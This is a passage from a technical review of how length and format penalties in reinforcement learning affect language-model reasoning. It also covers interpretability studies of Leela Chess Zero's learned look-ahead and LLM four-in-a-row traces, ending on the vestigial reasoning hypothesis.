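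A model that drops the reasoning block may still be reasoning, because it could write its steps inside the answer block. Sanyal and colleagues print three pairs of responses from Qwen-2.5 7B to competition problems. In two of the three answer-only responses, the answer block begins with steps towards a solution, such as defining a variable for a ship's speed. The third answer block contains only a number. All three answer-only responses give wrong answers, while the strict model's responses contain the right values.

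Three selected examples cannot show how often the steps moved. In one Qwen run, the average response became much shorter when the model switched formats, so at least some text was lost. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can eliminate a format, but weaker evidence that it eliminates reasoning. Counting the reasoning steps left inside the answer blocks would resolve much of this uncertainty.

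The prompts also differed. Under the strict rule, the prompt told the model to think first and then respond, while under the flexible rule it said the model could choose to think if it was not comfortable answering. This invitation to answer directly may explain some of the difference in results, so the optimiser may not be solely responsible.

The large format reward may be one reason training could favour a less accurate format. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 6.9 percentage points, which reduces its reward by 0.069 × 8 = 0.55 per question, since a right answer scores 8 points more than a wrong one. A valid format scores 7 points more than an invalid one, so the model would recover this loss if an answer block alone were valid 8 percentage points more often than a response with both blocks. A gap of that size is plausible early in training, when models often get the markers wrong. Later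 the model might produce both formats reliably, but by then it would rarely write a reasoning block, so training would have few chances to reinforce the block for improving the answers.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute the result to a general preference for whatever part of the reward is easiest to learn. To test this, they rewarded three nested formats equally: a final answer in a box, that boxed answer inside an answer block, and the full sequence of reasoning and answer. The models learned them in that order. When the full sequence earned four times as much as the box, the models still learned the box first, but after about 150 to 200 training steps they made progress on the other two together.

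In another test, each response could qualify for only one of the three formats, and the models chose the easiest in every run. But that format accepted any text that ended in a boxed answer, so a model could use it and still write out all its reasoning without markers. These tests give clearer evidence of a preference for simple formatting than of a preference for less thought.

The switch to short answers also required a large change in the model. Many training programs penalise a model for moving away from the original model's probabilities. A model trained with this penalty set to 0.1 switched to the shorter format and earned more reward, but a model trained with it set to 0.3 did not. A stronger penalty can therefore preserve the model's written reasoning, although it will also slow any improvement that requires a large change.

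### Penalties on whole answers and on single steps

Rewards that penalise length usually apply the penalty to the answer as a whole. Li, Li and colleagues argue in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) that this removes essential steps along with redundant ones. Their method, SWAP, puts most of the penalty on steps that seem to contribute little.

SWAP divides the reasoning into chunks of about 350 tokens and measures how likely the model is to give the correct answer after each one. The gain g_k of chunk k is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If a response is longer than the median correct response in its group, SWAP calculates a total penalty from the excess:

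P = (L − L_target) / L_target

SWAP divides P among the chunks in proportion to exp(−g_k/τ), where τ controls how sharply the division depends on the gains. For example, a 3,000-token response with a target of 2,000 has a total penalty of 0.5. If its three chunks have gains of 0, 0 and 1, and τ is 1, their penalties are about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.08. SWAP also rewards chunks that raise the probability of the correct answer above its previous highest value. It applies the penalty and the reward only to responses whose final answer is correct.

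Li and colleagues trained a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on five problem sets, including MATH-500, which has 500 problems, and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder competition with 30 problems each year.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of five tests | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
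| Original model | 83.4% | 26.7% | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Penalty on whole answer | 79.5% | 29.8% | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Progress reward, no length penalty | 85.7% | 32.5% | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Fixed penalty for every step | 83.7% | 25.2% | 49.1% | 2,250 |
| Total penalty spread evenly over steps | 86.4% | 32.9% | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 86.5% | 33.9% | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Compared with the original model, the penalty on whole answers shortened responses by over 56% and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9 percentage points. Average accuracy across the five tests still rose by 0.9 points, because the model did better on several harder sets. But its average was 3.9 points lower than that of the version trained with a progress reward and no length penalty. Further training can therefore raise accuracy enough to offset the loss from a length penalty, so a comparison with only the original model can miss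 that loss.

SWAP kept accuracy, as Li and colleagues intended, but so did the same total penalty spread evenly over all the steps. Targeting the unimportant steps saved about a quarter of the tokens without changing average accuracy. The progress reward may have done more than the targeting to protect accuracy, but this can't be determined from the table because the model with a penalty on whole answers also lacked that reward.

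SWAP's results also depended on the strength of its step-level signal. At low strengths, accuracy on MATH-500 stayed above 87.5% while the average response fell from 3,374 tokens to 1,868. On the two AIME sets, accuracy dropped sharply once the strength passed about 0.4. The table's results use a strength of 0.3. A developer who chose the strength using MATH-500 alone could easily set it too high for AIME.

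SWAP can count a step as unimportant when it checks a correct answer and finds no mistake, because the step may hardly change the answer's probability. The same kind of check would be valuable when the first answer was wrong. If such errors are rare in training, SWAP could teach the model to leave out the check, much as Prodigy could discard a rule it had not used recently.

### Whether poor optimisation explains the losses

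Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue instead that earlier methods lost accuracy because of faults in the training algorithm. They corrected three of these faults and used a very simple penalty, a reward of zero for any answer over 4,000 tokens.

Cutting answers off makes the rewards within a group very noisy, so dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts the advantages. DLER instead divides by a figure calculated over the whole training batch. On AIME 2024, this change alone gave about 3 points more accuracy than GRPO with roughly the same number of tokens.

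Another fault made the model's responses too alike. GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. About 1% of tokens hit a limit, and those that hit the upper limit were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to start a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit kept the model exploring different approaches.

The remaining fault was that the model could learn little from many of the questions. At the start of training, all 16 answers scored zero for nearly half the questions, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were correct for about 40% of questions, and the model began to write shorter answers than the limit required. DLER discards both kinds of question and samples replacements. With this change, the average response shrank quickly at first, then grew back towards the limit.

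For DeepSeek's reasoning model with 7 billion weights, the results were:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.60% | 94.21% | 3,999 | 1,634 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.40% | 55.62% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| AMC | 82.90% | 84.41% | 7,461 | 2,512 |
| Minerva | 49.79% | 53.88% | 5,199 | 2,058 |
| Olympiad | 58.21% | 60.48% | 8,837 | 2,592 |

The average length fell by 69%, and by 77% for the 1.5-billion-weight model, which also improved on all five tests. Liu and colleagues then combined the corrected algorithm with more elaborate penalties from earlier work. These penalties shifted the balance between accuracy and length but did not improve the trade-off, which supports the view that the uncorrected algorithm had been the main obstacle.

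Much of the removed text came from attempts that would have failed anyway. On AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-weight model averaged 245 steps in correct answers and 736 in wrong ones. After training, these averages fell to 108 and 131. The time saved can also be used for more attempts. The trained model produced 256 answers per question in 85 seconds, while the original took 93 seconds to produce one. At least one of the 256 was correct for 83% of the questions, although a user without the answer key would still have to identify it.

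Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a stronger model, Nemotron-8B, with a limit of 6,000 tokens. Responses became about 55% shorter, but accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024, while improving slightly on three of the other four tests. They attribute the drop to the public training data, which may have been too easy for this model. When they added only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down, to the original weights, the drop disappeared and responses were still 46% shorter than the original model's. The drop is uncertain because 2.9 points is less than one problem on a 30-problem test, even with 16 answers to each problem.

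DLER's main results compare the trained model with the original, so they don't show how accurate the same training would have made it without a length limit. Tan and colleagues included a run without a length penalty for the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the penalty scored 52.7%, compared with 49.6% for the original and 55.0% for the model trained with ordinary GRPO, which has no penalty. On AIME 2025, the figures were 39.2%, 39.8% and 42.0%. The penalised model looks roughly as good as the original, or better, but it scored 2 to 3 points below the model trained without the penalty.

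On the easier tests in that experiment, AMC and MATH-500, the model with shortened reasoning beat ordinary GRPO by 2.4 and 1.0 points. A better algorithm can reduce the damage from a length penalty. Testing whether it can remove the damage on the hardest problems would require a comparison with an equally good algorithm that has no penalty.

### Penalties that depend on difficulty

If hard questions need longer reasoning, the penalty can be weaker for them. The training program does not know in advance which questions are hard, so it usually estimates difficulty from the share of correct answers in each group. Tan and colleagues, for example, multiply a correct answer's length penalty by

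α(1 − e^(−αδ))

where δ is the number of correct answers in the group and α is 0.2. With two correct answers out of eight the factor is 0.066, and with eight it is 0.160.

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison of fixed and difficulty-aware penalties in *Apriel-Reasoner*. They trained the same 15-billion-weight model once with each penalty, using the same data and algorithm. The fixed penalty grew as an answer approached the maximum length. For correct answers, the difficulty-aware version multiplied this penalty by the share of answers in the group that were correct. If a quarter of the answers were correct, those answers received a quarter of the usual penalty.

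| Test | Original | Fixed penalty | Difficulty-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 tokens | 78.3%, 11,300 tokens |
| GPQA (science) | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 68.9%, 4,500 tokens | 69.8%, 5,800 tokens |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 76.4%, 3,500 tokens | 75.6%, 1,500 tokens | 77.3%, 1,900 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens | 67.7%, 7,000 tokens | 70.8%, 7,400 tokens |

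On AIME 2025, the model trained with the difficulty-aware penalty scored 6.6 points higher than the fixed-penalty model while using only 2% more tokens. On the problems that the fixed-penalty model solved most easily, the difficulty-aware model's correct answers were 6% shorter. On the hardest problems it wrote more, and accuracy rose from 10% to 22%. Pardinas and colleagues caution that the test has only 30 problems and that they trained only one base model, but the difficulty-aware model also scored higher on the other three tests.

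To see what had become shorter, they used another language model to divide the AIME responses into steps. The responses had about as many steps after difficulty-aware training as before it, but in correct answers each step had about 35% fewer tokens. By this way of counting, the model had mostly learned to express its steps more briefly.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, point out another problem with hard questions. A wrong answer earns zero and has no length penalty, so it in effect counts as zero tokens in the average length against which the program compares the correct answers. If two of eight answers are correct and each has 4,000 tokens, that average is 1,000. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the effect in this example, since the correct answers are equally long, but some algorithms omit that division.

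The method compares lengths only among correct answers and multiplies the result by the share of answers that are correct. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight model scored 26.5% on AIME 2025 after training with this method. Without the multiplication, it scored 21.9%, the same as before training, while accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed. The benefit did not carry over fully to a second model, which scored 31.1% on AIME 2025 before training, 29.8% after training with this method and 30.8% after training without a penalty.

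Hard problems are not the only ones at risk. In the same experiments, an ordinary length penalty did its greatest damage on GSM8K, the easiest test:

| Model and test | No length penalty | Ordinary length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, GSM8K | 85.1%, 1,921 tokens | 76.1%, 421 tokens |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 25.0%, 11,202 tokens | 23.3%, 10,160 tokens |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B, GSM8K | 87.2%, 1,424 tokens | 77.2%, 224 tokens |
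| DeepScaleR 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 30.8%, 7,994 tokens | 27.5%, 6,437 tokens |

The training data came only from AIME and AMC competitions. The models may have learned to write very little when a question looked easy by competition standards, and then done the same on word problems that still needed several steps. The strong pressure to shorten responses in groups with no wrong answers could have contributed. The models in the two columns were also trained with different algorithms, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

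Estimating difficulty from the share of correct answers is not always enough to preserve accuracy. *Learning When to Stop* (Ning, Kuo and Gomes, 2025) studied latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing words. It rewarded shorter reasoning if every answer in the group was correct, and longer reasoning otherwise. One version of the 1-billion-weight model used 53% fewer reasoning tokens on school-level problems, and its accuracy went from 49.7% to 50.1%. Another version used 62% fewer, but its accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.1%.

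In the other experiments, a model that writes fewer words may still carry out the same steps internally. This experiment removes that doubt, because each latent step is a complete pass through the network, so fewer latent steps mean less computation. One version could do without more than half of that computation, while the other probably lost some that it needed.

All these methods can use the share of correct answers only during training. In use, the model has to set the amount of reasoning from the question alone, so it depends on having learned to detect hard cases well. A question that looks easy but contains an unusual difficulty may still get too little reasoning.

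### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The length penalty would be less of a concern if the extra reasoning were harmful. Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, as in DLER's step counts, and Ning and colleagues found the same pattern in latent reasoning. But difficult questions produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, so the pattern does not show that length caused the errors.

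Some long responses fail because of their length, as when a model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens without giving an answer. In preliminary tests, Tan and colleagues found excessive repetition in about 10% of responses. Tan's and Peng's teams both tested models with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, while the original DeepSeek models averaged 11,000 to 12,000 on AIME 2025. The limit may have cut off some correct reasoning, which would make a shorter style look more accurate by comparison than it would under a higher limit.

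Li and colleagues used a limit of 32,768 tokens, which makes this less likely. Their version with an evenly spread length penalty wrote 18% fewer tokens than the one with the same progress reward but no length penalty. It was also more accurate on all five tests, though by only 0.9 points on average. The removed text may have been causing mistakes, or the penalty may have improved learning in another way.

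The same reasoning step can raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others. Suppose a model checks its first answer, and the check corrects 30% of wrong answers but spoils 2% of right ones. If the first answer is right 90% of the time, the check corrects 3.0 answers in every hundred and spoils 1.8, for a net gain of 1.2. If the first answer is right 98% of the time, the check corrects 0.6 and spoils nearly 2.0, for a net loss of about 1.4. The check improves accuracy only when the first answer is right less than about 94% of the time. Training on easy questions would therefore remove the check even without a length penalty, and the model would then lack it on harder questions, where it would help.

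## Looking inside: solutions and look-ahead that are computed but not used

A chess network that misses a winning queen sacrifice may never have calculated the mate that follows, or it may have calculated the mate and played another move. Both failures look the same on the board, and the measures used in the length-penalty experiments, accuracy and token counts, cannot distinguish them either. A network that never calculates the mate needs more training or more computing time, but if it calculates the mate without using it, the information is still there and changing the network's last stages may be enough. Researchers can sometimes tell which happened by examining the numbers inside the network while it chooses a move.

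### Look-ahead in a single pass

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a strong chess engine similar to AlphaZero. It normally runs a Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network. The network's two main outputs are a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The network can also choose a move without the search, in one pass through its 15 layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether that single pass includes look-ahead, meaning computation that represents future moves and affects the present choice. Vendrov and a commenter had disagreed about a similar question for AlphaZero's policy network.

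Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates all the lists at every layer. Researchers can therefore look for information about a move in the lists for the squares it involves. In one test puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

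Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. Activations are the numbers a network computes from a particular input. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, such as one with a piece added or removed. They then reran the original, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered copy. If the correct move became much less likely, the output had depended on information stored at that square and layer. To avoid alterations that any simple heuristic would detect, they kept only those that had a large effect on Leela's choice and a small effect on a weaker network's.

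They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the square where White's follow-up move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the follow-up square in the middle layers and the first move's square in the late layers.

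This order suggests that information about the follow-up travels to the square of the first move. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much each square draws from every other. Jenner and colleagues examined these routes by ablation, which here means setting weights to zero and measuring the effect. In a head labelled L12H12, they zeroed only the weight that lets the first move's square draw on the follow-up square. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

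Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In the knight puzzle, a rook head could carry information about what the rook would attack from h4. Jenner and colleagues took puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the follow-up move and blocked information from leaving that move's square through the heads for the relevant piece. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

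They also trained a probe, a simple classifier like the one that detected the unused pictures in Kirichenko and colleagues' networks. It identified the follow-up square with 92% accuracy, compared with only 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, so the probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself. A probe can show only that information is present, so the evidence that Leela uses it comes from the patching and ablation results.

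All of this evidence comes from selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In 83% of these, Black's reply lands on the same square as White's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the rest. The network may choose most of its moves in ordinary games without look-ahead.

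*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined later moves in the solutions. In most kinds of five-ply puzzle, patching the square of the fifth ply affected the choice of the first move. Probes for the seventh ply had low accuracy, but did better than probes on a random network. The mechanism varied with the position. Head L12H12 was most important when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the follow-up landed elsewhere, while in two other patterns no single head had a strong effect. Probes also found information about the opponent's replies, although patching those squares had little direct effect.

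Jenner and colleagues had not tested whether the network compares several lines of play, as a search does. Cruz studied 609 puzzles that had an alternative line of play and found that corrupting the squares relevant to one line often made the network choose the other. This is evidence against the view that policy networks contain only heuristics about the current position. It does not establish how the network compares the lines, or whether its procedure meets Vendrov's definition of search.

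### Correct moves that disappear before the output

Jenner and colleagues had filtered out the puzzles Leela failed. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied those failures in the same network using the logit lens. This method skips the later layers and passes the activations after an intermediate layer directly to the network's normal output stage. The result is the move probabilities the network would produce if it stopped at that layer.

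As a check, Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play each other in a tournament. The policy's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from 351 at the input to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 (the second-to-last layer, since numbering starts at 0) and 2,268 at the final output. So the later layers improve play a great deal overall.

The top-ranked move often changes from layer to layer. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the early layers rank captures highest. The top move in layers 9 and 10 is a queen check that loses the queen, and layer 12 gives a quiet rook move a probability of 52%. The knight sacrifice has a probability of 49% after layer 13 and 88% in the final output.

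In other puzzles, an intermediate layer produces the correct move but the final output favours a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, although the final output usually still gives the correct move some probability. They collected 8,648 of them using Jenner and colleagues' filters, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles under the same filters. For forgotten puzzles, they also required the network to give more than 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones were on the board, which showed that it could complete the solution after being given the first move.

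The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two. The correct first move is a check in 76.9% of cases and a capture in 77.9%, but the network instead chooses a quiet move in 68.3%. Sacrifices occur in 87.3% of the solutions, though the filters select for sacrifices. In 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, which give a fairer comparison, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those solved.

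### Whether the network had calculated the solution

An intermediate layer could rank the correct move first by luck, because early layers tend to rank captures highly and most of the solutions are captures. To find out whether look-ahead was involved, Sandmann and colleagues applied Jenner and colleagues' tests to the forgotten puzzles.

The results were similar to those for solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker. Patching the follow-up square again had an unusually large effect. Look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, judged by a threshold that random squares exceed 5% of the time. Probes identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 61.6% of cases, removing the one important weight in L12H12 had a larger effect than removing all the others. In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing that weight cut the correct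 move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

The presence of look-ahead does not prove that it produced the correct answer. Sandmann and colleagues therefore tested 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. Removing the L12H12 weight took the move out of first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they instead removed the other weight that the head relied on most. Also removing the corresponding weight in a second head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

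The intermediate answer therefore depended on look-ahead in a large share of these puzzles. The true share may be higher, because information can take other routes through the network. A heuristic may have found the move in the remaining puzzles, so not all 8,648 cases should count as solutions that the network calculated and then discarded.

After the correct move is played, the value output gives an average win probability of 75.6%, and it rates that position above the one after Leela's chosen move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. But at the puzzle position, it gives a win probability of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. The look-ahead therefore has little influence on either output. Part of the network represents the winning line, but the overall evaluation is close to what would be right if Leela's own poor move were played.

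### Steering against safe play

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranked first after the last attention step, so most of the change came in the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. To find out what the late layers favoured, Sandmann and colleagues used chess concepts from Stockfish 8, an older engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation function by hand. One term measures the safety of the king, for example, and another measures threats against the opponent's pieces. For a concept c, they defined a layer's preference as

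Δc = Σ π(m) [c(s_m) − c(s)]

where s is the current position, s_m is the position after move m, π(m) is the layer's probability for that move, and the sum covers all legal moves. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 30. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5 points.

In ordinary games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. They gave less weight than earlier layers did to moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king. Sandmann and colleagues call this tendency a safety prior, where "prior" means a general expectation about good moves rather than the probability of one particular move.

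They tested its effect by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations to strengthen or weaken a tendency. For each concept, they used 10,000 positions from ordinary games between engines to calculate which change in the activations would most increase the network's preference. They could then push the activations in the opposite direction. The best setting reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats at layer 13. It raised the share of unfiltered puzzles solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, as the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose it.

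Steering could work by making sacrifices and captures more likely, without undoing anything specific to the forgotten puzzles. Concepts that separated these moves from others did tend to steer better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 on two measures. However, three of the four safety-related concepts worked better than this relationship predicted, and random changes had much less effect. Steering at layer 2 provided further evidence against this explanation. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the unfiltered set, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds arose in the final layer, so the early change had mostly weakened the late rejection of the move.

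The best setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had previously solved. Combining this with the other results gives an estimate of about 450 forgotten puzzles among the 10,000 unfiltered ones, and about 700 that had not been solved at any layer. A move's absence from every logit-lens reading is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information to find it. The relevant calculation may be present but too weak to put the move first, or steering may have helped a simple attacking heuristic guess correctly.

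### A preference that fails in rare positions

Leela's policy learns to reproduce the results of a search. The training program sets each move's target probability to its share of the search's visits. Perhaps the search also rejects the sacrifices in forgotten puzzles, in which case the network would only be reproducing its training targets.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the training search on each forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which was its most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. The network's final output gave the correct move a median probability of only 15.9%, down from 26.2% after layer 13. By the network's training score, layer 13 was closer to the target than the final output in 77.5% of cases.

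These positions probably never occurred in training. If they had, the training program would have adjusted the weights towards the solution. A tendency to avoid risky sacrifices is useful in most positions, but the network applies the same weights to every position, so it can carry over to positions where it fails. The late layers help much more often than they hurt in normal play, as their Elo ratings show.

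The training scores allow a rough comparison of how much the last layer helps and hurts. They use cross-entropy, which measures mismatch with the target, so lower is better. The last layer improves the average from 1.026 to 0.523 on solved puzzles and worsens it from 1.716 to 2.223 on forgotten ones. If training contained only these two groups, the last layer would help on average as long as forgotten puzzles made up less than about half of the total. The researchers selected the groups by whether the final output was right, which exaggerates the contrast, but a layer that hurts on a few puzzles can clearly persist if it helps on most.

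This failure differs from the harmful shortcuts that a length penalty can favour. Leela's network runs the same number of layers in every position, so ignoring the result of its look-ahead saves no computing time. Rewarding longer computation would therefore not directly correct the failure. Training on more examples of sound sacrifices might, because it would penalise the network for rejecting them in its later layers.

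External search can also recover the missing move. The table shows how often the full engine played the correct first move after examining different numbers of positions, for the normal policy and for one taken from layer 13.

| Positions examined | Forgotten, normal policy | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, normal policy | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
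| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

With enough search, the engine solves nearly all of the forgotten puzzles, partly because the value output correctly indicates a win once the sacrifice has been played. The engine needs more search to solve them when it uses the normal policy. A program that used the network without search would not have this correction.

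Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran the look-ahead and steering tests on only one network. Stockfish's hand-made terms are also proxies, because they describe the position one move ahead in human concepts, while the network may represent risk in some other way. The steering results are good evidence that a preference related to safe play causes many of the failures, but they don't show how the network implements it.

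### Written look-ahead in four-in-a-row

A language model may write out some of its look-ahead as text, so researchers can compare the moves it discusses with the move it plays. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Less has been written about this game than about chess, so the models were less likely to be repeating moves from their training data.

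The tournament had 27 entrants, including a few models entered twice with different amounts of reasoning, and each pair played four games. Full written reasoning was available for only 14 entrants, which left 9,696 traces for analysis. GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree of the moves discussed in the trace. Compared with 140 trees made by hand, GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and matched completely in 75.0%.

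The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, so a typical trace considered the model's own move and sometimes the opponent's reply. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 plies ahead in the same game. The comparison is uncertain because the human estimate came from fitting a model to people's moves, while the language models' figure came from their text.

Models that considered more moves won more often. GPT-OSS-120B produced larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. Across the entrants, the number of first moves considered (breadth) predicted the win rate, but depth added nothing once Chen and colleagues controlled for breadth. This regression could easily miss a modest benefit from depth, because there were only 14 entrants and breadth and depth rose together.

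They then asked which parts of each tree predicted the chosen move. All their statistical models scored positions with the same kind of function, which counted features such as two or three pieces in an open line. The full-tree version scored the ends of each line and worked back by minimax. The myopic version scored only the position after each first move and ignored everything deeper. An intermediate version gave deeper positions a weight γ:

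V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ × (best value among the next positions)

where h(s) is the score of position s and "best" means best for the player to move. With γ = 0 this is the myopic version, and with γ = 1 it is the full-tree version.

The myopic version predicted moves better than the full-tree version for all 13 entrants with enough data, and the fitted γ was close to zero for each. Where their predictions differed, only the myopic version was right on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree version was right on 512. Deeper analysis may still have mattered on some of those 512 turns.

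The myopic version's scoring function already includes some short-range look-ahead. It scores an open line of three pieces highly because that line threatens to win on the next move. The full-tree version also had to assume that the replies in the text were the only ones available. If a language model considered other replies without writing them down, minimax on the written tree would give the wrong values. A better fit for the myopic version is therefore only indirect evidence that the models ignored their deeper analysis.

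### Deleting paragraphs from the reasoning

For a more direct test, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the traces of three models and had each model choose its move again using only the remaining text. They used another language model to label each paragraph's purpose, the first move analysed in it and how many plies ahead the analysis went. Deleting only the final announcement of the move changed the choice in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows the effect of deleting that announcement along with other text.

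| Additional text deleted | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All analysis of the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Longest analysis of another move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Analysis of the chosen move, except paragraphs at depth 1 | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs restored | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The analysis of the chosen move clearly affected the choice, and restoring the paragraphs at depth 1 removed most of the effect. Also restoring the deeper paragraphs changed the effect by at most 2.1 percentage points. This supports the statistical result that the written look-ahead beyond the first move had little influence.

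The deeper analysis could still have affected what the model wrote next. Suppose a model works through four plies, finds that the opponent cannot stop a win, and then writes that its first move looks strong. If this verdict is labelled depth 1, deleting the four-ply analysis leaves its conclusion in place. The experiment measures whether the model needs to reread the deeper text when it chooses, not whether it needed to write that text to reach its verdict.

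The models may also have done some of their reasoning without writing it down. When Chen and colleagues deleted the final announcement and all analysis of the chosen move, the models still made the same choice in 40% to 68% of turns. They could have recalculated the move internally or inferred it from hints in the remaining paragraphs.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write deep look-ahead and then ignore it. A transformer may have difficulty passing values back through a long text, or it may have learned to rely on obvious threats instead. Ignoring deep analysis may also be sensible if the model often makes mistakes about future positions. If it predicts each ply correctly 90% of the time, a four-ply line is right only 66% of the time. Errors grew similarly over longer sequences in the MuZero experiments. In that case the look-ahead would be a poor use of tokens,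 but making the model follow it could worsen its moves.

The results come from one game and from models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer models may make more use of what they write.

### Vestigial reasoning

The vestigial reasoning hypothesis is the idea that text can stay in a model's written reasoning after it has stopped helping, like organs that remain in a species after losing their function. This can happen because when a whole answer earns a high reward, reinforcement learning usually makes all of its text more likely, including parts that contributed nothing.

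Suppose a model has to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule. Early in training, writing a 300-token discussion of the applicant's income raises its accuracy from 60% to 90%, so training reinforces the discussion. Later the model learns to apply the rule internally and is right 95% of the time with or without the discussion. Both kinds of answer now earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model to drop the discussion. A penalty of 0.0001 per token on correct answers would lower the average reward for including it by about 0.029 (0.95 × 300 × 0.0001), and training would then favour leaving it out.

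Chen and colleagues' deletion results fit this account, since removing the deeper paragraphs had almost no effect on the final choice. They note that if the model is not penalised for computation, training does not select against unused deliberation. The main DLER results also fit, since responses became much shorter with no loss of accuracy.

Other results limit the hypothesis. Deleting all analysis of the chosen move changed many decisions, so a large part of the text was still useful. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning block disappeared even without a length penalty, and accuracy usually fell. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove old text, some of it useful. GPT-OSS-120B's better results at high effort also suggest that longer reasoning can help, even if some of it is wasted.

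The four-in-a-row results also do not establish that the deep look-ahead is vestigial in the strict sense, because it may never have helped. The models could have learned to write it by imitating human discussions of games. Researchers could test this by repeating the deletions on versions of a model saved at different points in training. If the text is vestigial, deleting it should change many answers early in training and few later.

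## Systems in use: game engines, Eurisko and reasoning models

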